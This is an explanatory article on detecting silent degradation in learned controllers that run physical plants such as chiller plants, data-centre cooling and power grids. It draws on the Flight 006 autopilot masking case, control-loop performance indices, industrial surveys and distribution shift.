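# Monitoring AI control components whose contribution is invisible until they fail

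## What AI control components do and why their contribution is hard to see

An AI control component is software that uses a model fitted to data to help run a physical system. It may forecast demand for a power grid, choose water temperatures for a cooling plant or adjust a chemical process in a gas plant. Conventional controllers usually carry out its choices, fixed safety limits constrain them, and human operators watch the result. When the plant is running well, operators see normal temperatures and pressures. They might see much the same if the component were contributing half of what it did a year earlier, because energy use also depends on the weather and other controllers make up for part of the loss. Silent degradation is a loss of performance or safety margin that triggers no alarm and does not show in the quantities operators watch. How to detect it depends on what the component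 does and where it sits among the other controllers.

### A cooling plant and its controllers

In a control loop, a controller repeatedly measures a process, compares the measurement with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Engineers call the target the setpoint, and the device that carries out the action (a valve, a fan, a pump motor) the actuator.

The chiller plant of a large building contains many such loops. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two of these plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. Chilled water picks up heat from the indoor air and carries it to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine. The chiller moves the heat into a separate circuit of condenser water, and pumps send that water to cooling towers outside, where evaporation carries the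 heat away. Each chiller has a setpoint for the temperature of its chilled water, say 7°C. If the sensor reads 8°C, the chiller's controller makes the compressor work harder.

That controller is a regulatory controller, which is fast, usually conventional, and holds one measured quantity at its setpoint. Chemical plants have the same arrangement. According to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023), the regulatory layer acts within seconds and absorbs rapid disturbances, typically with PID controllers, which compute their output from the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. A supervisory controller works more slowly and chooses setpoints or schedules for the regulatory controllers below it. In chemical plants it usually relies on model predictive control, which uses a model of the process to plan actions over a short horizon, applies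 the first action and then plans again. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) explains that in buildings, a building management system connects the central plant's control loops to the local loops in each zone.

In most chiller plants, a set of rules called the sequence of operations acts as the supervisory controller. It determines which machines run and what setpoints they get. Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane replaced those rules with a learned controller, meaning one whose decisions depend on a model or policy fitted to data. Every five minutes, the controller took in 50 measurements and sampled about 100,000 permissible combinations of 12 settings. Neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 operating constraints. The controller discarded the combinations likely to break a constraint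 and chose from the rest, usually to minimize predicted energy use and sometimes to gather new data. The team refitted the networks every day.

The learned controller sent setpoints and on/off commands to the building management system rather than directly to the compressors. That system ran its own safety checks and could change a command before the equipment received it. The team measured energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, compared with Trane's rules.

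### Scheduling, balancing and stabilising

AI now does more in physical systems than choose setpoints to save energy. Its work divides roughly into scheduling (deciding ahead of time what should run and when), balancing (matching supply to demand as both move) and stabilising (holding a process steady against disturbances). Some deployments still pass the model's output through a person before it reaches the plant, while others send it directly.

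In scheduling, AI mostly advises. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, uses machine learning to forecast how much charge the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). These forecasts are inputs to the schedule, and ERCOT describes machine learning in real-time operations as support for operators' decisions. Other American utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Without that record, a utility will struggle to tell later whether the AI's advice got worse.

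Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, uses AI to balance its grid, which means ordering more or less power whenever generation and consumption don't match. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* describes software that predicts the coming imbalance, chooses the cheapest suitable reserve and activates it without waiting for a person. The software first uses a reserve that control rooms traditionally activate by hand, and keeps the automatic reserve for critical situations. The tool began as decision support, but control-room staff hardly used it, partly because it took so much of their time. Swissgrid introduced a fully automatic version between January and May 2025, and operators now regularly check and categorise its results.

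A change like that removes a crude but frequent test of the tool. While it only advised, operators who used it had to compare each recommendation with their own judgement. Swissgrid also says that the real-time problem is more than people can analyse. If so, an operator who looks over the results can spot a bizarre activation but probably not a run of slightly expensive ones.

The clearest recent deployment of AI for stabilising a process is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) installed several coordinated agents there, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) in a simulator of the plant. They directly control acid gas removal, in which a liquid amine absorbs unwanted gases from the raw gas and steam then cleans the amine for reuse. Yokogawa introduced the agents in three phases and connected them to the existing control system to keep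 its safety functions. It reports initial results of 10–15% lower amine and steam use, about 5% lower power use, better process stability and far fewer manual interventions by operators. These are a vendor's figures from an evaluation still under way, and Yokogawa neither describes the baseline nor quantifies the stability gain. Fewer interventions benefit the plant, but they also give operators fewer occasions to notice what the agents are doing.

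Data-centre operators have also moved towards automated control. Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) describes the company's adaptive cooling controls as completely automated and contrasts them with the older practice of technicians working from dashboards. A software gateway between the model and the plant can reject a recommendation, and the model then learns not to make similar ones.

### Google's data centres, 2016 to 2026

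The best-known example of AI in plant control moved early from recommending actions to taking them, and its public record shows how hard it is for outsiders to track what an AI component contributes.

In July 2016, Evans and Gao announced a system that recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers, in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*. The team had trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the team could screen out recommendations that would break an operating limit. Evans and Gao reported a cut of up to 40% in cooling energy. Their evidence included a graph of a typical test day on which the team turned the recommendations on and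 later off. This was a weak test because weather and computing load can change within a day, but it compared the same plant with and without the component.

Operators then complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, reported that the AI now set the controls itself every five minutes in several data centres. The local control system checked each action against its own limits, and operators could leave AI mode at any time and return to the site's older rules. Over nine months, the reported improvement in kilowatts of input per ton of cooling rose from 12% to around 30%, which Gamble and Gao attributed to growing training data.

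That explanation may be right, but the comparison behind it cannot prove it. The baseline was the plant's performance before AI control. Measuring energy per ton of cooling corrects for how much heat the plant removed but not for outside temperature, and one operator praised the system for exploiting winter conditions. Repairs, new equipment and changes in computing load would also count towards the 30%. The published curve was a trailing twelve-month figure, so it would be slow to show a decline. If the true saving fell from 30% to 18% in one month, a simple average over the past twelve months would drop by only one percentage point that month.

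In 2018, Lazic and colleagues also criticised the 2016 figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility, and documented a 17.9% cost reduction at Google's data centres using model predictive control, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). The same paper cites savings of 14–21% from a learned controller in another company's production data centre in 2025. Nobody can rank these figures because the sites, measures and baselines all differ. In *AI cooling optimization* (2026), Uptime Institute still treats Google's 2016 result as the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what operators can achieve at their own facilities.

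Little public information exists about Google's current use of AI in data centre cooling. ITPro's *Google cuts datacentre energy use thanks to AI*, from 2016, reported only a plan to run the system in all the company's data centres from the following year. Latitude Media's *How Google's data centers are bending the efficiency curve*, an undated article that Google sponsored, mentions AI for "fine-tuned cooling" but doesn't name a site or a saving. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, April 2026) discusses the efficiency of the company's data centres at some length but doesn't mention AI cooling control. So Google very likely still uses AI in cooling, but the number of sites and the benefit are unknown.

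The company does publish the overall performance of its data centres. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives an average PUE of 1.09 across them for 2025, which is excellent but would hardly change if the AI stopped saving energy. Suppose that cooling accounts for 0.06 of the 0.09 overhead and that the AI saves 30% of the cooling energy. Losing all of that saving would raise the PUE from 1.09 to about 1.12, and a hot year or a few older buildings could have the same effect.

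### Three ways a contribution stays hidden

**The baseline is not measured.** A component's contribution in hour *t* is C(t) = E₀(t) − E₁(t), where E₁ is the energy the plant used with the component and E₀ is the energy it would have used without it. The meter records only E₁, so E₀, the counterfactual baseline, has to be estimated.

In a hypothetical July hour, the chiller plant's old rules would have used 1,000 kWh and the learned controller uses 870, a saving of 13%. A year later the weather is milder, and the rules would have needed only 900 kWh. But the equipment has aged and the model no longer fits it well, so the controller uses 873 kWh, a saving of only 3%. Anyone comparing energy use across the two summers would see almost no change, although most of the benefit has gone. Luo and colleagues had this problem in their trials because weather and building load changed energy use whichever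 controller was running. One of their remedies was to alternate the two controllers daily.

The accuracy of the model's predictions cannot replace a baseline, because a model can predict energy use very well under settings that waste energy. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, found that researchers seldom connect accuracy to realised energy outcomes and do not quantify the saving that a good forecast enables.

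**Other controllers compensate for the decline.** If the learned controller starts setting the condenser water too warm, the chillers' regulatory controllers run the compressors harder to keep delivering chilled water at 7°C. The building's occupants notice nothing until saturation, when an actuator reaches its limit and its controller can no longer compensate.

Supervisory safeguards can also hide a model's decline. A building management system that changes unsafe commands, or a gateway that rejects them, protects the plant from a failing model. If the share of altered commands rises from 2% to 40%, conventional rules determine many of the commands while the display still reads "AI mode". Operators can detect this only if they log commands both before and after the check.

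**Some control functions matter only in rare disturbances.** In a large power grid, generators in distant regions can begin to swing against one another, and some controllers exist to damp these oscillations. In calm conditions they do almost nothing, so a broken controller behaves much like a working one. A fault in a rarely used function, which engineers call a dormant fault, shows only when the function is needed or tested.

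These routes can combine, and they are harder to follow when the operator did not build the model. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller utilities often buy products with AI already built in and lack the bargaining power to have them changed. Such a utility may be unable to log raw outputs or switch the component off for a day unless the vendor provided a way to do so.

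### Continuous and contingent contributions

An AI control component's contribution can be continuous, like the energy a cooling optimiser saves every hour, or contingent, meaning that it has value only when some event occurs, like the damping of an oscillation once a year. How much an operator can learn from watching the component depends on which kind of contribution it makes.

When a component contributes continuously, evidence about its contribution accumulates quickly. Suppose the chiller plant's daily energy use, after correction for weather and load, has a standard deviation of 8% around its expected value. If the days are independent, the 30-day average has a standard error of about 1.5% (8 divided by the square root of 30), so a fall in the saving from 13% to 8% would be clear within a month. But if the correction leaves the baseline wrong by five points, the error will hide such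 a fall or create the appearance of one, however many days of data are collected. Monitoring this kind of component therefore means tracking its performance against a sound counterfactual baseline. Because the loss builds up gradually, detecting it a few weeks late wastes some electricity but does little other harm.

Operators learn far less about a contingent contribution by watching. Consider a damping function that the grid calls on once a year. If it fails on one call in ten, it has a 35% chance of getting through a decade without a visible failure. If it fails on one call in four, the chance is still about 6%. These probabilities hold only if the function stays the same. If someone changes a setting in the ninth year, the eight earlier successes are no evidence of how it will perform in the tenth. Operators therefore have to create the evidence themselves, by testing the function on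 purpose and by checking between tests that its sensors, communications and settings are correct. Delay in finding a fault also does more harm, because the failure comes all at once and in the middle of a disturbance.

Stewart and colleagues make a similar distinction based on the consequences of an action. They suggest that high-consequence actions such as autonomous protection, which disconnects equipment during a fault, may need a hybrid design with a fallback and manual control, while customer energy reports can tolerate more automation. But one component often makes both kinds of contribution. The learned controller in the chiller plant saves energy every hour, and it must also keep the water cold enough on the hottest afternoon of the decade. Its data barely cover those conditions, and good monthly savings don't show whether it can handle them.

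Installing an AI component can also turn a function that was in constant use into a backup. Before the AI took direct control of cooling in Google's data centres, the on-site rules were used every day, so daily operation could reveal any flaw in them. Under AI control, they became a fallback controller, the simpler controller or manual procedure that takes over when the AI component is switched off or fails. The plant needs them only when something has already gone wrong.

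## How feedback hides decline and which signals still show it

A feedback controller responds to an error regardless of its cause, so it compensates for a worn pump as readily as for a hot afternoon. A single small loop is enough to show how much decline this can hide.

In a simple example, a controller adjusts the input to a piece of equipment, up to a maximum of 100, to keep the output at a setpoint of 50. The output equals the input times the gain, which falls as the equipment wears or gets dirty. Like most PID controllers, this one keeps raising the input until the output returns to 50, which takes an input of 50 divided by the gain.

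| Gain | Input | Output | Unused input | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 63 | 50 | 37 | 80 |
| 0.6 | 83 | 50 | 17 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The equipment loses half its strength between the first row and the fourth, but the output stays the same. At a gain of 0.5 the input saturates, so any further loss directly reduces the output, which has dropped to 40 by the time the gain is 0.4. The decline is visible in the input from the start, but an operator who watches only the output sees a perfect record and then a sudden fault.

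The margin also shrinks faster as the decline goes on. The first loss of 0.1 in gain uses up about 6 units of input, while the loss from 0.6 to 0.5 uses up 17. The input reaches its limit after five losses of 0.1, though an engineer who extended the early trend in a straight line would expect it to take nine.

In practice the trouble usually starts sooner, because demand varies. With a gain of 0.6 the equipment can still hold 50, but it cannot deliver more than 60. If demand rises to 65 on a hot day, the output falls short even though nothing new has gone wrong. Healthy equipment would have delivered 65 with about a third of its range to spare.

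### Masking from below and from above

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators in process plants, warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against the changes it causes, so that trends become visible only when they are beyond control. She proposed that the automatic system monitor the variables for unusual movement as well as control them. She also argued that automatic systems should "fail obviously". Engineers tend to value graceful degradation, which is good for the plant but makes faults harder to notice.

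In Bainbridge's case the controller is sound and the plant beneath it is failing. When an AI component supplies the setpoints, that component can also fail while the equipment beneath it works properly, as with the chillers that kept delivering water at 7°C when the condenser water was too warm. Regulatory controllers measure their error against whatever setpoint they receive, so every loop on the operator's screen can look excellent while the loss appears only as a higher energy bill or less spare capacity.

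Even the energy bill is slow to show that a model is drifting, because a plant's energy use near its minimum rises roughly with the square of the setpoint error. If a condenser-water setpoint 1°C away from the best value adds 0.5% to energy use, then 2°C adds about 2% and 3°C about 4.5%. Cost is a more sensitive signal when the best operating point is at a limit. For example, if a refinery earns more from every extra barrel it can process, it loses about the same amount of money with each step back from the limit.

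Faults can also travel up through the layers. *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* (Desborough and Miller, 2002) describes a case from BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. A hydrocracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, had a model predictive controller and an optimiser that maximised the feed. The refinery upgraded both in 1998 without retesting the plant to update the models. That year the feed and the desired products changed, and a temperature oscillation appeared in one reactor and spread through the unit. The predictive controller was often at all its limits, so it could not work as intended, and the feed optimiser could not run safely.

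A consultant checked which limits were active and how the controller was tuned, and a separate assessment found four key PID controllers poorly tuned. The fix was to retune those four, update a small fraction of the models and change some temperature limits. Throughput rose once the feed optimiser was running again. An engineer who looked only at the top layer would have blamed the wrong component. Desborough and Miller worked for Honeywell, which sells this kind of service. The case involved no machine learning, but a learned supervisory controller depends on the PID loops below it in the same way.

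### China Airlines Flight 006

The best-documented case of a controller compensating until it no longer could comes from aviation and involved a conventional autopilot with no learned part. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet from Taipei to Los Angeles. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructed the next few minutes from the flight recorder.

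Shortly after 10:11 Pacific time, three engines sped up after a brief reduction in power, but the outermost engine on the right did not. About a minute and a half later, it stopped producing thrust. The engines on the left now tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot had no control over the rudder. It used only the roll-control surfaces on the wings, turning the pilots' control wheel further and further to the left.

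| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (autopilot's limit) | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at or near the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left | 64° right |

The wheel corresponds to the input in the worked example, and the bank angle to the output. While the wheel went from 7° to its limit, the bank hardly changed, and the heading drifted by only about 4° in nearly three minutes. The captain saw that airspeed was falling and concentrated on it. The NTSB found that the wheel was the only other thing in the cockpit that showed the situation getting worse. The wheel was not part of his regular instrument scan, and his hands were not on it.

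At about 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. Within four seconds the wheel had returned to centre, which removed the remaining compensation when the aircraft was already banked at 64°. It rolled over and dived, and the crew regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor his instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor and wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Masking explains only part of the accident, because the attitude indicator showed a growing bank to the right from 10:13:58. The captain missed it for about fifty seconds because he was looking at the airspeed.

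Judging by the times in the table, an alert on the input, set at half the autopilot's range, would have sounded by 10:13:10, at least 33 seconds before saturation and at least 100 seconds before the captain took over. Crews on two earlier flights that week had dealt with a loss of power in the same engine at high altitude, so the problem was manageable for a crew that noticed in time.

Boeing's training manual already used the position of the control wheel as a gauge of how much the autopilot was compensating. If an engine failed with the autopilot on, pilots were to add thrust and adjust the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, and only then disconnect the autopilot. The rudder would take over the steady load, so the autopilot would regain its range of control. Plant operators do much the same when they start a second pump because the first is running close to its maximum.

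Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, compares this flight with a less dramatic one. An airliner was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot corrected the growing imbalance without alerting the crew. They found the leak because the flight engineer noticed an odd reading on a fuel gauge and mentioned it. The captain did not notice until then that the control wheel was cocked to one side. Norman, a cognitive scientist, pointed out that a human co-pilot flying by hand would probably have remarked on having to correct more and more. He proposed that an autopilot should signal when it is compensating more than usual.

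He also recognized that cockpits already had too many alarms, each with a single threshold, and that crews had learned how unreliable they were. He wanted continual, more natural feedback, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to design it. A plant with thousands of loops has the same problem on a larger scale.

### Control effort, distance to saturation and time at constraints

Norman's "more than usual" corresponds fairly directly to control effort in a plant, which is how hard the actuators work to hold the setpoint. Most control systems can already log measures of it, such as how far a valve is open, how fast a fan turns, or how much power a compressor draws. The hard part is deciding what is usual, because effort also rises with load. A valve that is 60% open on a hot day may be healthy. If it was 50% open a year ago at the same load and outdoor temperature, something has changed, although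 the cause can't be identified from the valve position alone.

Falling effort can be a bad sign too. Suppose the sensor in the worked example drifts until it reads 10% too high, a kind of fault that also came up in the chiller-plant trial. The controller holds the reading at 50, so the true output is about 45. The input falls by 9%, which makes the plant look more efficient even though it is delivering less.

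How much an actuator moves is informative, as is its position. Desborough and Miller describe a plant where an environmental team checked the valves for hydrocarbon gas leaks and tightened the packing around the stems of the leaky ones. The tighter packing made the valves stick and then jump. Weeks later, operators complained that the loops had become sluggish and were oscillating, and the control engineer had the packing loosened. A log of valve commands could have shown the change well before anyone complained.

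Distance to saturation is the range an actuator has left. It needs to be measured at peak load, because a pump that averages 70% can still run at 100% every hot afternoon. It also depends on whether the limit used is the controller's or the equipment's. The 22.9° on Flight 006 was the most the autopilot could command, but the wheel itself could turn much further, and the recorder later showed it at 59° in the other direction. An AI component that chooses setpoints also has a permitted range, which is usually narrower than what the equipment can do. When its choices reach the edge of that range, a fixed limit is determining the setpoint, even if every valve and pump in the plant has spare capacity.

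The share of time a controller spends at its constraints is simple to count but easy to misread, because its meaning depends on the type of controller. A regulatory controller at a limit has no control in that direction. Desborough and Miller classed a loop as "open", meaning that no feedback was acting, if it was in manual mode or its output was stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the data. Model predictive controllers, however, generate much of their profit by running the plant at its limits, so an engineer needs to know which constraints are active and whether those are the right ones.

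Operators can also change the limits. Those who distrust a predictive controller often narrow the range it may use instead of switching it off. If a controller may move a temperature anywhere between 60°C and 80°C and someone narrows that to between 69°C and 71°C, the display still shows it in service even though it can do almost nothing. Logging every change to the limits, with a name and a reason, is an easy way to catch this. The same applies to the permitted ranges around an AI component.

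### The Harris index

The output still shows some trace of decline, because it recovers more slowly from disturbances. In the worked example, suppose that every minute the controller changes its input by half the current error. With a gain of 1.0, each minute leaves half of the error. With a gain of 0.6, it leaves 70%. A disturbance that used to shrink to less than a tenth of its size in four minutes now takes seven. The average output is still 50, but the output strays further from it.

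The Harris index, which T. J. Harris proposed in the late 1980s, is the minimum achievable variance of the output divided by the actual variance. A value of 1 means that no feedback controller could hold the output more tightly. *Control System Performance Monitoring* (Dumont, Kammer and colleagues, 2002) explains why engineers can estimate the index from ordinary operating data, without disturbing the plant.

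Every process has some delay between a change in the input and its first effect on the output. Whatever a disturbance does to the output during that delay, no feedback controller can prevent. The output's deviation from the setpoint can be written as the accumulated effect of random shocks, one per sample:

y(t) = e(t) + h₁e(t−1) + h₂e(t−2) + h₃e(t−3) + …

If the delay is *k* samples, the first *k* coefficients, counting the 1 in front of e(t), are the same under every feedback controller. The later ones depend on the controller, and the best conceivable controller would make them all zero. When the shocks are independent with variance 1, the output variance is the sum of the squared coefficients.

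Suppose an engineer fits such a model to a loop's records and gets the coefficients 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, with a delay of two samples. The unavoidable part is 1² + 0.8² = 1.64. The actual variance is 1² + 0.8² + 0.6² + 0.4² = 2.16. The index is 1.64/2.16 = 0.76, so about a quarter of the variance is in principle avoidable. (Dumont and colleagues put the ratio the other way up, which gives 1.32.)

The index also shows the decline in the worked example. If disturbances are random steps that persist and the delay is one sample, the index falls from 0.75 at a gain of 1.0 to 0.51 at a gain of 0.6. Meanwhile, the standard deviation of the output grows by about a fifth, which few people would notice on a trend display.

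The Harris index measures how tightly a loop holds its setpoint, not whether the setpoint is right. A supervisory controller could choose wasteful setpoints all year while every loop below it scored 0.9. For an AI component that chooses setpoints, the index therefore checks only the layer underneath. Desborough and Miller made the same point about model predictive control, writing that minimum variance has "virtually no relevance" for a controller whose purpose is to optimise within constraints.

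A low score also doesn't establish that another controller would do better. The minimum-variance benchmark doesn't account for limits on the input or for the loop's use of a PID controller, which may be unable to reach the benchmark even with the best tuning. Reaching it often takes violent movements that wear out valves. Dumont and colleagues describe a gentler benchmark, in which a disturbance shrinks by a fixed factor per sample after the delay. With a factor of 0.5, the benchmark variance in the example rises from 1.64 to 1.85, and the same loop scores 0.86 instead of 0.76 on the same data. The index is therefore more useful for following one loop over time than for deciding whether a particular score is good.

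Poor data can make even that comparison unreliable. The index is invalid if the loop is oscillating, so engineers have to check for oscillation first. Many plants also compress their records to save space, keeping a new value only if it differs enough from the last. In an example from Dumont and colleagues, compression raised the variance of the control error from 32 to 54, although the plots of the raw and compressed data looked much alike. An engineer who compared last year's raw data with this year's compressed data would see variance rise by about two-thirds even if the plant had not changed.

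These weaknesses may explain why the index has had less influence in industry than in universities. The review *Where Fault Detection and Diagnosis Meets MPC Performance Assessment* (2026) reports a survey by Bauer and colleagues in which the simpler a monitoring method was, the more respondents found it useful. It adds that the index means little when the data have no stable average, which is common in industrial records. Some commercial packages show only the standard deviation of each variable. More realistic benchmarks weigh the variance of the input as well as the output, but they take more computation, and some need a process model, which most loops don't have.

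If a controller contains a model, engineers can check more directly whether that model still describes the plant. When performance drops, either the model no longer fits the plant or the disturbances have grown. Dumont and colleagues describe a test that can distinguish the two. Engineers record the model's prediction errors while the controller is running, then switch the controller off and record how the output moves on its own. If the model is right, its prediction errors consist only of disturbances, so the two records should have the same statistical properties.

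When the test was applied to a lime kiln in the pulp and paper industry, it produced too little evidence to reject the model. The main reason given was that the controller was so cautious that it made few demands on its model. This is a reason to be careful about calling a model "valid", because a cautious controller can run for years on a mediocre model, and the flaw may only start to matter when someone asks for more performance.

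### What surveys of industrial plants found

Industry has decades of experience with controllers that nobody checks. The figures are from conventional control, mostly at least twenty years old, and often published by companies that sell monitoring, so they are historical evidence rather than an estimate of how plants perform today.

Desborough and Miller reported the largest sample, 26,000 PID controllers from a wide range of continuous process industries. Honeywell collected the data over about two years around 2000. An algorithm graded each control loop by combining a minimum-variance benchmark with a measure of oscillation, adjusted for what the loop controlled, such as flow, pressure or level. Honeywell then refined the grades with feedback from industry.

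| Grade | Share of loops |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 16% |
| Acceptable | 16% |
| Fair | 22% |
| Poor | 10% |
| Open loop | 36% |

Only a third of the loops were acceptable or better. Two studies from 1993 had found about the same proportion, so several years of new academic methods had made no visible difference. The 36% of loops that were open include some that are meant to be idle, such as a bypass used only at start-up, and Honeywell doesn't seem to have chosen the plants at random. But the fair and poor loops alone still made up nearly a third of the total. These plants were nevertheless running and selling their products, which illustrates the masking problem.

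The workload makes neglect on this scale easy to understand. Dumont and colleagues estimate that manually auditing one loop takes about two hours and that the average engineer is responsible for 400 loops. Auditing them all once would therefore take about 800 hours, or twenty working weeks with no other duties. They also cite a 1992 estimate that a control loop's performance has a half-life of about six months. If that is roughly right, many of the loops audited first would need attention again soon after the engineer finished the last one.

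Model predictive control declined in a similar way, and it is a closer parallel to AI because it also depends on a model of the plant. Desborough and Miller say that as many as 30% of these controllers were inoperative and that operators had clamped a similar number so tightly that they did almost nothing, but they give no sample for those figures. In *Best practices improve control system performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006), David Shook of the monitoring vendor Matrikon says, based on a 2003 conference paper, that predictive controllers and real-time optimisers commonly delivered only half their original value within three years. He also says that a quarter of installations fail within months and that only a tenth, the group using online monitoring, gain value over time. He gives no sample or method for this breakdown, and the result for online monitoring favours his company's business.

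The same article cites average uptimes of 86% in a survey by Shell and 77% in a study of ethylene plants. Those figures seem high given a loss of half the value, probably because uptime counts all the hours a controller is switched on, including those when it is clamped. Managers who rely on uptime can therefore lose a benefit without seeing any change in their figures. Measuring "hours in AI mode" would have the same flaw.

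Shook's account of the causes is more persuasive than his percentages. The project team that installed the controller moved on and left thin documentation. Heat exchangers fouled, and the models no longer matched the plant. Or the market changed, and a controller tuned for maximum output kept running after the goal had become minimum cost. Operators then narrowed the limits or switched the controller off because it did things they didn't understand. A learned controller that its owners refit every day, like the one in the chiller-plant trial, should suffer less from stale models, but refitting doesn't fix a sticking valve, a narrowed limit or an objective that no longer suits the business.

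### Monitoring performance and adapting to it

Since the Harris index doesn't suit constrained optimisers and uptime gives too little information, one newer approach defines acceptable performance from days when the plant itself ran well. Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, tested this on a detailed simulation of a district heating network with one heating station and five consumers. The predictive controller was learned in the strict sense that it used a neural network as its model of the heating network.

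Researchers in one study described each 12-hour period by the average and variance of four quantities: the system's efficiency, its generation cost, its violations of operating limits and the total heat demand. They argue that no single measure is enough. Predictions can get worse without harming control, and cost means little without demand, so they included demand as well.

For the baseline they ran the controller for 35 days under conditions in which it worked acceptably, and computed the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the eight numbers. The distance of a new period *z* from the baseline is

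T² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The covariance matrix makes this better than eight separate alarms. Suppose the only two numbers were cost and demand, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, T² is about 1, which is normal. If cost is one standard deviation above average while demand is one below, T² is 20. Each number on its own is ordinary in both cases, but high cost at low demand is what a failing controller would produce.

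With eight numbers, Mallick and colleagues set the threshold at 15.51, which 95% of acceptable periods should stay below if the data follow a normal distribution. Their data were not quite normal, so they call the threshold an informed heuristic. Even with normal data, one acceptable period in twenty would exceed it, or about one every ten days with two periods a day. In their tests, the system therefore responded only after three days of persistent violation.

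The system first responds by using reinforcement learning to adjust the controller's penalties and safety margins while the plant keeps running, without changing the neural network. If that doesn't bring T² back down, the system retrains the neural network with new data. Retraining is more reliable, but getting informative data from a real plant can require disturbing the process or even disconnecting part of it.

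Mallick and colleagues introduced three faults, each after three days of normal running. In one, the water leaving the heating station was 1°C colder than the controller had requested. In another, demand moved slightly outside the range that the neural network had learned from. T² exceeded the threshold both times, but adjusting penalties and margins was enough, and T² stayed below the threshold after the eighth day. In the third, demand moved much further outside that range. Adjustment failed, but refitting the network restored acceptable performance.

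This is direct evidence that closed-loop monitoring can catch decline in a learned controller, but only in simulation and for three faults that the researchers chose and introduced abruptly. A decline spread over a year would be harder to detect. The method compares the controller with its own 35-day baseline, so if it wasted energy throughout that period, the same waste would always count as acceptable. Because T² measures distance from the baseline in any direction, a real improvement could also set off the alarm.

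Automatic adaptation adds another layer of compensation. When the water was 1°C too cold, the controller learned to work around the fault, and T² returned to normal even though the fault remained. In the test with slightly shifted demand, the adapted controller kept within its limits by acting more cautiously, which made it slightly less efficient. An operator who saw only T² would conclude after a week that all was well. The remaining evidence would be how often adaptation had triggered and how far the penalties and margins had moved from their original values. These measures need to be logged and given their own limits because they show how much the controller is compensating, as the control wheel did on Flight 006.

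## How data shift once a learned controller acts on the plant

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a model and the data it receives in use. In the district heating simulation, the shift came from outside the controller, through colder water or unfamiliar demand. A learned controller can also cause a shift, because its choices determine the plant's operating conditions and therefore the data the plant produces.

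A model that predicts a chiller plant's energy use from the weather, the building's cooling load and the plant's settings can become unreliable in three ways. First, a heatwave or a new tenant can bring conditions that are rare in the records. Second, the plant can change, for example when tubes foul or a technician recalibrates a sensor, and then the model is wrong even in familiar conditions. Third, the controller can choose settings that nobody has tried in the current weather. If the old rules always kept condenser water at 24°C on mild days, the records contain no mild days with the water at 20°C, so any prediction of energy use at that setting is a guess.

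When an optimiser compares 100,000 combinations of settings and picks the one for which a model predicts the lowest energy use, it tends to pick one whose energy use the model underestimates. The model can therefore have small errors on average but much larger ones at the settings the optimiser picks.

The three kinds of shift need different responses. More data will eventually cover a new kind of weather. A fouled tube needs cleaning, and refitting the model may only hide the fouling. Someone has to try the settings that the old rules never used.

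### From training data to deployment

*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) distinguishes between the errors that arise when engineers train a neural network on a plant's records and then let it act on the plant. Lippi writes about robotics, but the argument applies to any feedback loop.

The problem can begin before deployment, when engineers collect data. They can seldom leave an unstable plant uncontrolled, so they record it with a conventional controller running. That controller reacts to disturbances that no sensor measures, so its actions are correlated with them in the records, and a network can wrongly attribute the effect of one to the other. Lippi calls this identification bias.

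Suppose each unit of fan effort cools some water by 1°C, and the controller applies four units for every degree above the setpoint. Unmeasured heat that would otherwise warm the water by 5°C leaves it 1°C above the setpoint, with the fan at four units. Twice the heat leaves it 2°C above, with the fan at eight. In the records, more fan effort therefore goes with warmer water. A model fitted to these records would estimate that each unit of effort warms the water by 0.25°C, so both the sign and the size would be wrong. The chiller-plant team had a related problem, in which a model left out its own actions.

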